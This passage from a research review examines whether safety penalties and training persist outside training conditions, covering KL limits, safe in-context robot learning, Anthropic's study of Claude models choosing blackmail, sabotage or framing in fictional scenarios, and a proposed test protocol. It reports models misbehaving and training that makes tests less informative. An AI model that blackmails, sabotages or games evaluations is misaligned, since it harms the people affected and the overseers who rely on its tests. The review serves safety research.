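- **The situation is unfamiliar.** The theorem needs an event without precedent, but the experiment did not vary how familiar the conversation was.

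The theorem also assumes that harmful behaviour earns the highest rewards, and whether it does depends on how good the reward is. The theorem proves that a KL limit can fail for an idealised predictor, while the experiment shows only that a fairly tight limit can permit a simple, unhelpful habit. These results are enough to reject a KL limit as the only protection against a seriously flawed reward.

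The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference, built from several plausible models of the person, that gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one model assigns 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, and another assigns 0.6 and 0.4, the minimums are 0.6 and 0.1. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that the policy asks a human for help. If the true model of the person is among those considered, a policy that stays close to this reference also stays close to the person's behaviour. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model.

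### Robots with new layouts and limits

Changes in conditions are easier to define for robots and other controllers. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) trained policies on navigation tasks with goals and hazards near the centre, then tested them with both near the edges. In running tasks, they tested the policies with speed limits that were not used in training. The policies' parameters stayed fixed during testing, but they received a record of earlier episodes as input.

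One version, A-Lag, also used a multiplier during the test. The multiplier rose after each episode that went over the cost budget, making actions with a high predicted cost less likely in the next episode. With a simulated four-legged runner, A-Lag exceeded the budget in 18.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 35.6 per cent for the basic method. Most of that gap remained when the multiplier was held at zero, with A-Lag exceeding the budget in 21.0 per cent of episodes. Turning the multiplier on lowered the violation rate in all five environments, but for the four-legged runner it increased the average amount over budget from 1.56 to 2.23.

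A multiplier that keeps responding to real costs can correct for a limit that training never covered, which a finished policy with a fixed penalty can't do. The correction is modest here, partly because A-Lag predicts only the cost of the next step. It also begins only after the first violations, so it suits tasks where a few violations are tolerable. Kwon and colleagues compared methods on new tasks, but their results don't show how much safety each policy lost because of the change of task. In the driving test described earlier, every method scored lower on scenes that started from a poor position.

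### Training that carried over

Anthropic's work on Claude gives the clearest evidence that good behaviour can also spread. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of trials. The researchers think this was mainly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and included hardly any tasks in which the model used tools on its own.

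The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, all with a well-behaved response. That lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15 per cent. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 per cent. The researchers then used 3 million tokens of conversations less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This matched the larger set's result with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit.

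By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the test and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Training close to a test can make the test less informative without making the model much safer. The quality of the responses also mattered. The rate was 19 per cent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

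Most of these experiments used supervised examples, though Kutasov and colleagues say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning. In one such comparison, they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary chat tasks. The tools were never useful, but scores on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios improved faster. They also found that improvements from documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. They don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward.

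### A test protocol

None of these studies compares the same safety penalty in the loss and in the reward outside the training conditions, so they don't show which placement makes the behaviour last. The closest evidence is the earlier comparison of KL estimators, where K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on unfamiliar science questions, but it measured accuracy rather than safety.

Before training starts, the designer should list the features that always accompany the unwanted behaviour in the training data, and use that list to choose the new situations. Each of the following tests either separates the unwanted behaviour from one of these features or puts pressure on the trained policy.

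| Test | What to run | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Cue removed or reversed | Wet floors without signs, and signs on dry floors | The usual pairing |
| Training cue in a new task | Unrelated questions in the format of the training data | The same questions in a plain format |
| New setting | Tasks with tools if training used chat, or new layouts and limits for a robot | The policy before safety training |
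| Bad start | An answer that already begins harmfully, or a robot already in the crowded ward | The same task from a normal start |
| Penalty removed | More task training with the penalty weight at zero | More training with the penalty still on |
| Further training | Harmless data on a new subject, then a small harmful set | The same training on a policy that never had the penalty |

The first four tests should use the system exactly as it will run. If a cost critic or a multiplier will be switched off after training, it should be off in the test.

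If the wet corridor is still the quicker route after the penalty is removed, continued training will eventually send the robot back through it. That alone doesn't show that the penalty failed. The informative measure is the number of updates before the robot returns, compared with a policy that never had the penalty. The first measurement should come after only a few updates, since six were enough to undo most of the safety training in Llama 2. Further training on harmless data is a fairer test of durability, because nothing in that data rewards the unwanted behaviour.

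Detecting rare failures takes large samples. If 0.41 per cent of answers are misaligned, the designer needs about 730 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The designer should keep the results for each question and each cue separate, because an average can hide one bad context. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, so the designer should also test every version of a question at several lengths.

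The designer should keep some situations unused until the final check and replace any that are later added to training. Even a broad set of tests can miss something serious. In a 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had given no sign of misalignment as severe as it later found. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the rules.

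To compare the two placements, the designer should train one set of policies with the penalty in the loss and another with it in the reward, using several seeds for each. The two sets should match in task performance and in how often the unwanted behaviour occurs under training conditions. Otherwise, a difference in situations outside training may only mean that one penalty was stronger.
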